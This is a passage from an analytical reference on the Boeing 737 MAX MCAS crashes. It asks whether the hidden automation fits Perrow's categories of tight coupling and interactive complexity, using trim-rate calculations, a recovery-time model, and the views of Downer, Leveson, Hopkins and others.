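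Lemme's argument is a convincing criticism of the design, although he made it knowing about both crashes. The dispute about the calculation matters less for explaining the crashes, since both began in ordinary climbing flight, where the "major" rating applied. It matters more whether pilots could contain a false activation without the cutout, and that depends on how much time they had.

### How fast the stabilizer moved

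A full low-speed activation of 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second takes 9.3 seconds. If a second one follows after a five-second pause, the total is

9.3 + 5 + 9.3 = 23.6 seconds

for 5 degrees of travel, which is more than the stabilizer's whole nose-down range from its central position. This calculation is correct only if the pilot uses the trim switch in between, because a stuck vane alone could not reset MCAS.

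A brief touch of the pilot's electric trim switch was enough to reset MCAS. The switch moved the stabilizer at 0.2 degrees a second with the flaps up, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Suppose the stabilizer starts at 5 units and the pilot trims for one second after the first activation.

| Time | Event | Stabilizer position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | MCAS starts | 5.0 units |
| 9.3 s | First activation ends | 2.5 units |
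| 10.3 s | Pilot releases the trim switch | 2.7 units |
| 15.3 s | MCAS starts again | 2.7 units |
| 24.5 s | Second activation ends | 0.2 units |

The aircraft is then almost at the nose-down stop, less than half a minute after the trouble began. The pilot's trim was also slower than MCAS. To undo a full activation, a pilot had to hold the thumb switch for 12.5 seconds, and the next activation could begin five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

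After the Lion Air crash, investigators had crews respond to MCAS activations in Boeing's engineering simulator. The crews needed significant force to hold the column after one activation. After two activations without opposing trim, one participant called the column "too heavy". In another session the crews trimmed only in short bursts, as on the accident flight, and could not hold their altitude with the column. The recorder on Lion Air 610 shows a pull of 103 pounds near the end, while the aircraft was still descending. Certification rules allow 75 pounds for a short time with both hands, and 10 pounds for longer periods.

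### How fast pilots were expected to respond

Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds, one to recognise it and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traces these numbers to FAA guidance that test pilots should wait that long before correcting a fault, so that the test is not unrealistically easy. Manufacturers had come to treat the delay as a prediction of how quickly airline pilots would act.

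The panel found no studies to support the figures. The three-second reaction time goes back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In several FAA studies, private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study of working airline pilots also found much longer times than the guidance gives, even for events the pilots expected. Even so, manufacturers had to justify the recognition time they assumed only if it was less than one second.

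The choice of response time determined how far out of place Boeing expected the stabilizer to get.

| Case | Rate | Time | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's out-of-trim demonstration | 0.2° a second | 3 s | 0.6° |
| The same delay at the MCAS rate | 0.27° a second | 3 s | 0.81° |
| One second to recognise, three to react | 0.27° a second | 4 s | 1.08° |
| No trim input during a full activation | 0.27° a second | 9.3 s | 2.5° |

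Boeing regarded a movement of about one degree as manageable. KNKT found that Boeing's simulator tests of false activation had never gone to the full 2.5 degrees. In the passages Lemme reproduces, Boeing's explanation is that three seconds of movement would not reach that limit at low speed. Boeing thus did not test the effect of slower pilot reactions because it assumed pilots would react quickly.

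On Lion Air 610, the captain took about ten seconds to use the trim switch at the first activation and eight at the second. KNKT considers the delay understandable because he was already countering the movement with the control column.

### Why Boeing thought repetition did not matter

The Joint Authorities Technical Review records that Boeing judged repeated false activations no worse than a single one because it assumed the crew would re-trim after each. This assumption followed FAA guidance, which expects pilots to relieve heavy forces on the control column immediately, by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.

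The reasoning is valid only if pilots fully restore the trim each time, because any shortfalls add up. Boeing's analysis therefore assumed that pilots would restore the slack every few seconds, and it did not allow for a pilot who was distracted or did not understand why this was needed. The panel recommended that manufacturers test such cases in future, such as a failure to trim out the fault.

Even perfect trimming would have been hard work. A pilot who stopped each movement after three seconds would need another four to reverse it and would then have five seconds before the next, a cycle of about 12 seconds. If the pilot let each movement finish, the cycle would be about 27 seconds. The Lion Air recorder logged more than 20 movements in six minutes, so the average cycle was at most 18 seconds, between those two figures.

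### MCAS and Perrow's list

Most of Perrow's traits of tight coupling fit MCAS, though not all of them fit equally well.

| Trait | What was true of MCAS | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | It could start again five seconds after each trim input | Good, although a single activation ended by itself |
| The order of steps is fixed | Pilots needed to restore the trim before using the trim cutout switches | Good |
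| Only one method reaches the goal | There were three ways to counter it, but only the cutout switches disabled it | Partial |
| Little slack in equipment or staff | One vane, one computer, one trim motor and two busy pilots | Good |
| Buffers exist only where designers put them | Boeing's designers had provided the column cutout and then bypassed it | Good |
| Substitutes are few and chosen in advance | Thumb switch, cutout switches and hand wheel | Partial |

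The order of steps mattered because the cutout switches left pilots with only the hand wheel for trimming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that this wheel gets harder to turn as the aircraft goes faster and further out of trim. A crew that used the switches too early could stop MCAS and still be unable to reverse its effects. The review panel wanted the emergency procedure to stress trimming first. It also noticed that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the wheel, so a pilot practising there would not have discovered the problem.

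The last row fits only partly because some remedies turned up by luck, which Perrow associates with loose coupling. Extending the flaps stopped MCAS, although no procedure listed this for that purpose. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, an extra pilot happened to be sitting in the observer's seat. *The Skill Assumption*, a paper by van Paassen, Reitsma and colleagues on why the crews did not start the runaway checklist, suggests that this pilot had time to recognise the trim as the main threat because he was not busy flying. An airline could not count on having an extra pilot in the cockpit.

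### Six minutes is a long time

An obvious objection is that the Lion Air crew had enough time to act. The captain countered MCAS for about six minutes and kept the aircraft near its altitude, and either pilot could have moved the cutout switches in a second or two. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, so the Lion Air crew had plenty of time by comparison.

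This is a good objection to any argument based only on time. It also shows that the 24-second calculation applies only if nobody trims properly, which was not the case for most of the flight. The crew of the previous flight had the three minutes and 40 seconds they needed to understand the problem because they kept trimming.

But the captain had those six minutes only because he kept correcting the trim, and he could not stop to think without the trim getting worse. When he handed control to the first officer, who was less practised, the trim stood at 5.4 units. One eight-second activation took it to 3.4, and the first officer restored only 0.2. Later activations took it further down, and the margin that the captain had maintained for minutes was soon gone.

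Coupling also depends on what people can do with the time they have. In Tilcsik's example of Thanksgiving dinner, the date is fixed, but there is also only one turkey and, in most homes, one oven, so a spoiled bird is hard to replace even if the cook notices early. The Lion Air crew likewise had time but few ways to recover, and the one pilots use by instinct was no longer available.

The slack test separates two kinds of slack, time and the ability to stop or undo an action, by considering whether more of either would have prevented the accident if nothing else had changed. It is doubtful that more time alone would have saved Lion Air 610, because the crew had not identified the problem after six minutes. A way to stop the action seems much more likely to have helped. With a working column cutout, the captain's first pull would probably have halted the stabilizer within about a degree of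 its starting position, and he could have landed without knowing what MCAS was. Boeing could not have included that cutout in the aircraft as designed, however, because it would have prevented MCAS from doing its job. A limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer in total would have served the same purpose without that conflict.

### What secrecy adds

If Boeing had described MCAS fully in the manual, the function would still have moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, started again after five seconds and bypassed the column cutout, so its coupling would have been just as tight. On this account, the authority MCAS had belongs under tight coupling, and the fact that it was hidden is a separate matter.

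No historical case cleanly separates the two factors. Pilots knew about Speed Trim, which left the column cutout working, while MCAS was hidden from them and bypassed the cutout. The factors were separated a little after the Lion Air crash, when Boeing told airlines about MCAS without changing the software. Its message of 10 November 2018 gave the function's speed and its 2.5-degree limit, and listed the trim switches and cutout switches as ways to oppose it. Lemme points out that Boeing did not state in the message that pulling the column would no longer stop the trim. Pilots had to infer this because the list did not include pulling the column.

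Secrecy could still have slowed the crews down. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that a memorised emergency checklist works only if pilots recognise its trigger almost instinctively, because reasoning from scratch takes too long. The runaway checklist applied to trim movement that "occurs continuously", but MCAS moved the trim in bursts, against the direction the pilot had just trimmed. Pilots who had never heard of MCAS had no familiar pattern to recognise.

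The same paper argues that a paragraph in the manual may not have been enough, because pilots would have needed to practise recognising the failure in a simulator, with the competing alarms and realistic control forces. A defender of the coupling view can accept this and reply that pilots respond slowly for many reasons, including surprise, fatigue, inexperience and, in this case, ignorance of MCAS. On this view, a design with enough slack would have tolerated a slow response from any of these causes.

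Limited disclosure may have mattered more at an earlier stage, when the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. The FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing, so secrecy is at most part of the explanation. But to the extent that regulators lacked the facts, poor disclosure helped a tightly coupled design enter service.

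## The case that it is both

When MCAS first activated on Lion Air 610, the captain took about ten seconds to reach for the trim switch. He did not know what he was dealing with, and the stabilizer kept moving in the meantime. Those who class hidden automation under both of Perrow's properties see interactive complexity in his confusion and tight coupling in the lack of time to resolve it. They argue that both matter because a crew can cope with a puzzling fault if it has an hour to work it out, or with a fast one if it recognises the fault at once.

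Perrow's wording gives this view some support. In a passage that the Ohio *Book Review* quotes, he describes the interactions in a normal accident as "incomprehensible for some critical period of time". Whether an interaction that baffles people for ten minutes is dangerous or just a nuisance depends on whether they have two minutes to respond or a day. If complexity already involves time, the two properties may be hard to separate.

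### Engines and flight controls

Naor, Adler and colleagues (2020), in *Psychological safety in aviation new product development teams*, applied Perrow's theory to the MAX. Boeing moved the engines forward and added MCAS to deal with the effect on handling. This made two safety-critical systems, the engines and the flight controls, interdependent. Naor and colleagues call this a tightly coupled link and conclude that it was prone to catastrophic failure because it would behave in ways that are difficult to foresee, understand or prevent.

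This reasoning merges two of Perrow's terms. It explains the danger of tight coupling by citing behaviour that is hard to foresee and understand, which Perrow calls interactive complexity. It does not show that the link lacked slack, or that a lack of slack makes interactions harder to foresee. The study also makes two separate claims that would support a better argument. One is that pilots had too little time to respond, which concerns tight coupling, and the other is that the complexity of MCAS kept them from switching it off, which concerns interactive complexity.

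The link that failed ran from the vane to the stabilizer. The engines were not part of it, since MCAS took no reading from them in flight. The link would have been just as dangerous whatever Boeing's reason for building it.

Most of the study is about safety culture, the priorities and habits that determine how an organisation treats risk. Naor and colleagues fault Boeing's leaders for not committing enough to safety under time pressure. They recommend testing prototypes carefully, providing extensive simulator training and delegating less certification work to manufacturers. These measures address avoidable mistakes, whereas Perrow's theory is about accidents that would happen even without such mistakes.

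### Does tight coupling produce complexity?

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue for joining the two properties. Leveson is a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They define a tightly coupled system as a highly interdependent one, in which a change in one part can rapidly affect many others. They conclude from the definitions that tight coupling "leads to interactive complexity".

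Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that Perrow considered interactive complexity and tight coupling independent and that engineers do not. In engineering, coupling means how much, and in what way, one component's behaviour can affect another component. The amount and type of coupling therefore determine how the components interact when the system is running, and so how much of it people can see and follow.

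The argument works if coupling means interdependence, but Perrow meant a lack of slack. His grid includes systems with only one of the two properties, such as dams, which are tightly coupled but linear, and universities, which are complex but loosely coupled. An engineer might reply that a dam has few connections and is therefore not very coupled, but that uses the word in a different sense from Perrow's. Even if coupling does produce complexity, cause and effect are still distinct, and one can ask which of them a particular crew could not handle.

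Leveson and colleagues also distinguish several types of coupling, including data, control and time coupling, which are more useful for describing MCAS than the general claim. The vane that fed the stall warning, the flight instruments and MCAS is an example of data coupling. MCAS's power to command the trim motor and bypass the column cutout is control coupling, and the five-second pause before it could start again is time coupling. A designer could change any one of these without changing the others. Slowing the motor would have given pilots more time but left them with the same confusing alarms. Comparing the two vanes would have prevented most false activations without slowing the motor. In Perrow's terms, the shared vane is mainly an example of interactive complexity and the short pause mainly one of tight coupling, so the two properties look separable at the design stage.

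### How they run together in an emergency

Complexity and coupling are harder to separate once something has gone wrong. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a survey of accident theories by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reports the organisational theorist Karl Weick's argument that both change in a crisis, whereas Perrow treated them as fairly stable features of a system. Weick's example is the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife. The airport was crowded and visibility was poor, and errors in the radio exchanges between the tower and the aircraft then made the situation more complex and more tightly coupled.

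The same survey describes a gas blow-out at Snorre A, a Norwegian oil platform. The crew had to pump heavy drilling mud into the well to regain control of it, and the pumps needed the main power supply. The crew had shut that supply down to avoid igniting the gas rising through the sea. A supply vessel could not bring more mud, because its engines might also have ignited the gas. The crew had few ways to recover, which is tight coupling. They had few because each remedy had a side effect elsewhere, which is interactive complexity.

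Two of the remedies for MCAS interacted with the system in ways that pilots could not see and that took away some of their slack. Using the trim cutout switches too early could leave pilots with a hand wheel too heavy to turn, and a short press of the thumb switch reset MCAS. This supports "both" better than any definition does, because it shows how interactive complexity made the coupling tighter.

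### A model of recovery time

A simple model, which is this reference's own and not Perrow's, makes the claim more exact. Operators recover only if

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time available

The time available runs from the start of the fault until recovery is no longer possible. Hiding the automation mainly makes the fault take longer to diagnose, though it can also delay noticing it. Automation with fast, strong authority shortens the time available.

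Nuclear safety analysts routinely make this kind of comparison. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) explains that they check whether a control-room crew can finish a task within its time limit. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes a method that divides human action more finely, into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams.

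Suppose that a crew takes 3 seconds to notice a fault in an automated function and 5 seconds to act once it knows what to do. Diagnosis takes 10 seconds if the crew has heard of the function and 60 if it has not. The function leaves 25 seconds for recovery, and a weaker version would leave 90. These numbers are hypothetical, although 25 seconds is close to the time in which two MCAS activations could move the stabilizer to its stop if the crew barely opposed them.

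| | 25 seconds available | 90 seconds available |
|---|---|---|
| Crew knows of the function and needs 18 seconds | Recovers | Recovers |
| Crew does not know and needs 68 seconds | Accident | Recovers |

With these numbers, secrecy and speed cause an accident only in combination, as one would expect from Perrow's theory.

The model makes an important simplification by treating the two sides of the inequality as independent. The Lion Air captain gained time by trimming, and he might have gained much more if he had known to restore the trim fully after each activation. Knowledge can therefore increase the time available as well as shorten diagnosis.

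### The disclosure test and the slack test

Changing one side of the inequality at a time gives two tests. The disclosure test is whether the operators would have avoided the accident if they had known of the authority and nothing else had changed. In the model, this replaces an uninformed crew's diagnosis time with an informed crew's. The slack test is whether the same uninformed crew would have avoided the accident with more time, or with a way to stop or undo the action.

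A way to stop the action, such as the column cutout, can make diagnosis unnecessary as well as add time. In the example, the crew would then need only the 8 seconds it takes to notice and act. This still counts as slack because the crew would have known no more about MCAS than before.

Small changes to the hypothetical numbers produce every combination of results. In each row below, the uninformed crew needs 68 seconds but has only 25, so the accident happens unless something changes.

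| Diagnosis if informed | Time with more slack | Disclosure test | Slack test | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 90 s | Yes, 18 is less than 25 | Yes, 68 is less than 90 | Both |
| 10 s | 60 s | Yes, 18 is less than 25 | No, 68 is more than 60 | Interactive complexity |
| 30 s | 90 s | No, 38 is more than 25 | Yes, 68 is less than 90 | Tight coupling |
| 30 s | 60 s | No, 38 is more than 25 | No, 68 is more than 60 | Neither change is enough alone |

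An informed crew might well need 30 seconds instead of 10 if it had to attend to several alarms at once. The classification depends on how much a given amount of information helps and how much extra time a given redesign provides, and both are hard to know.

Crews also differ, and the 2024 nuclear paper warns that a single estimate of the time required can mask the risk from variation between crews and plant conditions. Suppose that uninformed crews take from 10 to 110 seconds to diagnose the fault, with every value equally likely, and informed crews take from 5 to 25. With 25 seconds available, 17 remain for diagnosis, so 7 per cent of uninformed crews recover and 60 per cent of informed ones do. If the uninformed crews have 90 seconds instead, 72 per cent of them recover. Both changes help a great deal, but some crews would still fail to recover with either one. For a whole fleet, it makes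 more sense to ask how much each change reduces the risk than to expect a yes-or-no answer.

### Perrow's dilemma

Perrow's dilemma about who should be in charge also supports the case for "both", because complexity calls for operator discretion and tight coupling calls for central control. SINTEF explains that central control can include emergency drills that an organisation has prescribed in advance.

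Weick and others who study organisations with unusually good safety records think an organisation need not choose between the two, because central training can prepare people to act on their own in a consistent way. Dulac and colleagues accept this for simple cases. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing. This works because sailors can use the power only to move towards a safe state, and they need no wider knowledge to use it well. The same freedom is riskier at a busy airport. Leveson and colleagues mention pilots who abandoned a landing and came too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. They argue that operators who must decide on the spot instead of following a procedure usually need information about the whole system.

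A hidden function undermines both discretion and prescribed control. Discretion is of little use to pilots who lack the information to exercise it, and an action that looks sensible, such as a brief press of the trim switch, may do harm. Prescribed control suffers because nobody can train a crew to respond to a function that the manual omits, and the runaway stabilizer checklist did not fit what MCAS did. According to MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024), Boeing sent MAX operators a bulletin on 6 November 2018, about eight days after the first crash, and a message describing MCAS four days later.

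The column cutout on earlier 737s resembled the sailor's power to abort. By bypassing it, Boeing moved a decision from the cockpit to software its engineers had written years earlier, but still relied on the crew to step in if the software was wrong. Perrow found that risky systems fairly consistently leaned too far towards central control, and thought this reflected the preferences of designers and managers.

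However, the dilemma does not settle the classification. Secrecy damaged both discretion and training, so treating them as separate evidence for two properties would count one cause twice. Disclosure would have prevented much of that damage. The bypass is different, because pilots who had read about it would still have lacked the cutout.

### What would count against "both"

The answer "both" risks explaining nothing, because it could fit every accident. Anyone looking back at a disaster can find something the operators misunderstood and something they had no time to do. SINTEF lists the objection that Perrow's terms are too vague for anyone to test his theory, and Perrow saw a related danger. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he concedes that he may have inferred how complex and tightly coupled some industries are from a rough idea of how often they have system accidents.

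The two tests make the claim falsifiable. If hidden authority caused an accident through both properties together, either disclosure or more slack should have been enough to prevent it. If disclosure would have prevented the accident but slack would not, that would count against "both", because the uninformed crew could not have interpreted what they saw even with more time. The opposite result would also count against it, because the crew would have failed even if they had been informed.

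If neither informing the crew nor adding slack would have let it recover, the two changes need to be tested together. In the last row of the table above, an informed crew with extra slack would need 38 seconds and have 60, so it would recover. Either secrecy or speed alone would therefore have been enough to cause that accident, which is not the joint effect that Perrow describes. If the crew still failed after both changes, something else would have caused the accident.

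Anyone applying the tests has to decide beforehand how large each change is, because unlimited time or perfect knowledge would prevent almost any accident. For MCAS, a fair version of disclosure is a description in the manual with a matching checklist, and a fair version of slack is a working column cutout or a limit on the function's total movement. The Ethiopian Airlines flight is the nearest thing to a real test of disclosure, because it took off four months after Boeing told airlines about MCAS.

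Even if the answer to both tests were yes, that would support only the modest claim that the accident needed both properties. The stronger claim, that the two cannot be separated at all, conflicts with the tests, which work only if one can change what operators know without changing their slack. Anyone defending that claim would have to show that informing a crew always changes how much time it has. This is plausible for pilots who learn to restore the trim fully, but it would not be true of a function that acts once and cannot be reversed.

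## The case that it is neither

Perrow's theory may be the wrong one for the MAX. Much of the commentary on the crashes describes a more ordinary failure, in which a company relied on one sensor, misjudged how pilots would react and left the automated function out of the manual. On that view, theories of management, engineering knowledge or control explain hidden automation, and Perrow's two properties add little.

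### One sensor failed

In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) classes an electrical surge that damages an aircraft's wiring as a component failure accident, because one failure causes the next through predictable links. MCAS seems to fit this description. A vane gave a falsely high angle reading, the software accepted it, and the stabilizer moved as designed for that angle. Boeing had documented in 2015 that a sensor failure could cause this.

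Perrow counted accidents caused by a faulty cargo door latch on the DC-10, an older airliner, as system accidents. Downer disagrees because the latch was a single point of failure, a part whose failure alone is enough to cause an accident. The same reasoning would apply to a flight-control function that relied on one vane.

A defender of Perrow can reply that more than one part had failed, since Perrow counts procedures and manuals as parts. David, Momoh and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Swiss Cheese and STAMP Model*, sort the failures behind each crash into categories. Before Lion Air 610, maintenance staff had not properly tested the replacement vane, nobody had fully reported the trouble on the previous flight, and the manual omitted MCAS. Perrow also allows a system accident to start from a single source if what follows is unanticipated.

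Whether the rest was unanticipated is harder to settle. *The 737 MAX disaster as an organizational failure*, a post on the blog Understanding Society, concludes that Boeing installed a control system that could fail in "foreseeable flight conditions". But a foreseeable failure may not have been foreseen. Boeing had foreseen a false activation, but it expected the pilots to restore the trim and fly on. A sequence that nobody foresaw but that ordinary checks would have revealed has no obvious place in either of Perrow's two kinds of accident.

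### Does everyone have to try hard?

Perrow later defined a normal accident in a way that seems to exclude such cases. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he described it as one in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe" but failures still interact unexpectedly and spread. He argued that the 2011 meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan did not qualify because the plant's owner had admitted that it ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, evaded regulations and trained its workers poorly. He excluded BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico for similar reasons.

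By this standard the MAX crashes were not normal accidents either. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had missed established fail-safe techniques and departed from its own process instructions, which makes it difficult to argue that the company was trying very hard.

But the restriction also seems to exclude Three Mile Island. In his 2001 encyclopedia article, Perrow concedes that people at all levels of the company running the plant did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He was alarmed because an accident would eventually have happened even if they had. This suggests that a more sensible test is whether hard work would have prevented the accident. The MAX crashes would probably still be excluded, since Boeing was well able to add a comparison of the two vanes, which would have stopped most false activations.

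However, the restriction limits which accidents count as normal, not which systems count as complex or tightly coupled. Perrow writes that complexity and coupling "aided" the industrial disasters he excludes but did not cause them. Similarly, he argues that the 2008 financial crisis was not a normal accident, because people had ignored warnings for years, but that complexity made fraud easier and tight coupling let the failures spread. So even if the MAX crashes were not normal accidents, one can still ask which property the hidden function made worse.

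### A failure of management

Michael Cusumano, a management scholar, argues in Communications of the ACM that people at Boeing "were not stumped by the complexity or unpredictability of a new technology". They put profit first, failed to think through the consequences of their decisions, or kept quiet when they knew something was wrong.

Much of his evidence concerns training. In July 2014 Boeing decided that pilots of earlier 737s could fly the MAX without new simulator training, and offered airlines a refund of $1 million per aircraft if the pilots turned out to need it. In 2016 it let its test pilots finish their work in simulators, which did not reproduce MCAS properly or show what happened with faulty data. In a 2018 memo, Boeing gave pilots four seconds to recognise a false activation and ten to correct it.

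Cusumano also draws on a US House of Representatives report, published in September 2020 after an 18-month investigation with extensive access to Boeing's emails and documents. In some emails, employees bragged that they had "tricked" the FAA into believing that pilots needed no new training. If they had, the secrecy was partly deliberate and served a commercial promise.

His article is less reliable about the flights. He dates the Ethiopian Airlines crash to January 2019 instead of 10 March and calls the crew Egyptian. He also says the extra pilot on the earlier Lion Air flight knew about MCAS, which is doubtful because Boeing had not yet told airlines about it. These mistakes do not affect what he says about Boeing's decisions.

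Peter Lemme found that Boeing's engineers had stated their assumptions openly in the safety assessment. This suggests that they believed those assumptions, because people concealing a danger they understood would have had less reason to write them down. But the assessment could not help pilots who never saw it, and Boeing had not updated it for the larger limit. The evidence is consistent with Boeing's engineers being mistaken about the risk and some staff also misleading the regulator about training.

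Perrow was wary of explanations that rely on hindsight. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, Perrow (2011) remarks that one can always find a regulatory failure after an accident. His favourite example is a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia, which US inspectors approved soon after a gas leak at the company's Bhopal plant killed thousands. The same agency called the West Virginia plant "an accident waiting to happen" nine months later, after a leak there.

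This reply only partly answers Cusumano, because some of the warnings about MCAS came before the crashes. One was the 2015 document, and another came in 2016, when a Boeing test pilot raised problems with a colleague, according to *Employee Grievance Redressal and Corporate Ethics*.

A better reply is that the reason for hiding a function is separate from the effect of hiding it. If a clerk had dropped the page on MCAS from the manual by accident, Boeing would have been less to blame, but the captain of Lion Air 610 would have faced the same stick shaker, disagreeing instruments and unexplained trim movements. Commercial pressure may explain why Boeing left MCAS out of the manual, but we can't infer from it whether the omission made the aircraft more complex or more tightly coupled. Perrow also expected such pressure. In the 2001 article, he says that production pressure greatly increases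 the opportunities for small failures to interact.

The reply weakens the theory somewhat. Normal accidents are supposed to be inevitable, but if better management would have kept Boeing from hiding MCAS, then nothing about the aircraft made the secrecy inevitable. Still, complexity has some part even in Cusumano's account, since he worries that hardware and software may now be too complex for government experts to certify independently.

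### Two crashes in five months

Perrow's normal accident is a rare coincidence of small failures, so Downer infers that any particular one is very unlikely to happen twice. There may be a billion possible "billion-to-one" combinations, so it is reasonable to expect some accident eventually, but the combination at Three Mile Island might not recur even if the plant ran unaltered for ten thousand years. The MAX, by contrast, had two very similar crashes in less than five months.

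A rough calculation shows how badly coincidence explains them. David and colleagues put the MAX's flying time up to the second crash at about 400,000 hours. Suppose the necessary combination had a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in each flight hour. The expected number of crashes would then be

400,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.0004

and the chance of two or more would be about

0.0004² ÷ 2 = 0.00000008, or one in 12.5 million.

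Boeing's own figure for false vane readings was one in 100,000 hours, which gives

400,000 ÷ 100,000 = 4 false readings.

Three flights are known to have had a false reading. Not every false reading would trigger MCAS, but the crashes look much more like the result of a known failure rate than an extraordinary coincidence.

Downer acknowledges that Perrow is less explicit about recurrence than about the two properties, and some of Perrow's own examples do not fit it. The DC-10 door failed more than once, and three of the four failures at Three Mile Island had happened before, although not together.

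Perrow's followers can also point out that failures may interact without coinciding by chance. One bad vane could produce the whole confusing combination every time, and every MAX carried the same software, so a repeat was likely. Recurrence is evidence against chance, but it is what one would expect from a common-mode connection, which is one of Perrow's signs of complexity.

### Was it an epistemic accident?

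Downer proposes another category, the epistemic accident, for accidents that are unavoidable but do not depend on coincidence. An epistemic accident happens because a technological assumption turns out to be false, even though engineers had good reason to hold it beforehand.

His main example is Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988. The designers had divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch panels, with straps between them to confine any tear. They knew tiny cracks could form around rivets, but they believed no such crack could grow to 40 inches between inspections. On the Aloha aircraft, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets quickly joined into a tear that the straps could not confine.

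Boeing had tested for metal fatigue by pressurising a section of fuselage 150,000 times, and no major cracks appeared. But the test section was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory, while the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had flawed bonding and flew in salty air. Downer (2019) explains in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* that engineers can never be sure a test includes everything that matters, because the number of factors that might matter is potentially infinite and testers can control only some of them.

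Boeing's simulator sessions for MCAS had a similar defect, because they left out the competing alarms. On several of Downer's points, the crashes resemble an epistemic accident more than a normal accident.

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident | MCAS crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can engineers foresee it? | No | No | Largely yes |
| Where it is likely | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems | A complex, tightly coupled aircraft with a new use of the stabilizer |
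| Will it recur? | Unlikely | Likely | It did |
| Does it challenge engineers' beliefs? | Rarely | Yes | Yes, about how quickly pilots respond |
| Can engineers learn much from it? | No | Yes | Yes |

The difficulty is in the first row. Engineers at the manufacturer of Aloha's aircraft based their belief about cracks on decades of experience and extensive tests, whereas the four-second response time was conventional but had no studies behind it. Boeing's engineers also could have seen the danger of relying on one vane without a new discovery about pilots.

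The second crash fits the category of epistemic accident even less well, because Downer excludes disasters caused by an assumption that people have already identified as false. His 2010 paper describes two de Havilland Comet airliners that broke up within four months of each other in 1954. The first fell into the sea, and investigators could not work out that its square windows had concentrated stress at their corners, so the same mistake could destroy another aircraft. After Lion Air 610, by contrast, Boeing described MCAS to airlines within two weeks. By March 2019, Boeing and the FAA both knew that a crew had failed to respond as Boeing had assumed.

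Downer himself does not put the MAX crashes in his category, which he now calls "rational accidents". In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he describes them as "rooted in avoidable design shortcomings". He contrasts them with the obscure failures that usually bring down modern airliners, whose causes are hidden in the uncertainties of tests and models.

Even if the first crash were an epistemic accident, Perrow's properties could still apply to it. Downer's category concerns what engineers were entitled to believe, and they can be wrong about how parts interact or how much time a crew needs. Downer intended the category to complement Perrow's theory.

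### Are Perrow's terms clear enough to use?

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, doubts that normal accident theory is much use for any accident. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he argues that it covers very few cases, leaves its main concepts ill-defined and has little relevance to policy. He also thinks that attempts to broaden it with ideas about power and group interests amount to replacing it. In a later paper, *Issues in safety science*, he goes further and says that the theory "fails to explain any real accident".

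Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, attributes the meltdown, Perrow's central example, to management failures, particularly in communicating information. He adds that this explanation protects front-line operators from unfair blame just as well as Perrow's does.

Perrow's account of Three Mile Island contains evidence for both sides. Three of the failures had happened before, so better communication might have helped the operators. But Perrow reports that the designers had not imagined that pockets of steam could produce misleading information, or that the zirconium in the core could react with water, so managers had no warning about either to pass on.

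Hopkins's approach fits the MAX well, because Boeing had plenty of information to pass on to pilots and regulators. But poor communication explains only why the crews did not know about this function, not why their ignorance was so dangerous. The obvious reasons for the danger are the shared vane and the bypassed column cutout, which Perrow's terms describe reasonably well.

The complaint about definitions is harder to dismiss, because it is unclear whether "unexpected" means unexpected to the pilots or to the designers. Downer defends the normal accident as an ideal type, a simplified model that remains useful even when people disagree about whether a particular case fits it. That defence is fair for a concept used to describe accidents but less satisfactory for one used to predict them, because unclear terms make a prediction unclear.

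### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson's alternative starts from a different idea of what an accident is. Perrow looks for failures that interact, but Dulac and colleagues point out that parts can cause an accident while working as designed. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its software treated sensor noise as a sign that the craft had landed, and so failed to control its descent. MCAS likewise worked as designed, but on false information.

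Leveson's model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as keeping a system within constraints, such as never having the power on while someone has access to a high-voltage source. An accident happens when the people and machines responsible for a constraint fail to enforce it. These controllers form a hierarchy, with regulators above manufacturers and manufacturers above operators, and each level needs feedback from the one below. Each controller also needs a process model, an adequate picture of what it controls.

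Process models explain hidden automation neatly. The pilots and MCAS were both controlling the stabilizer, and each had an incorrect model of the aircraft. MCAS used a false angle of attack. The pilots did not know that a second controller was acting, so they could not understand why their corrections did not last.

STAMP also covers changes over time. Dulac and colleagues call it "asynchronous evolution" when one part of a system changes and related parts do not. This clearly happened when Boeing increased the MCAS limit fourfold but did not update the stabilizer safety assessment to match.

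David and colleagues, engineers at the Air Force Institute of Technology in Kaduna, Nigeria, applied the model to both crashes. They mapped control and feedback between the FAA, Boeing and the crews.

| Level | Its responsibility | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
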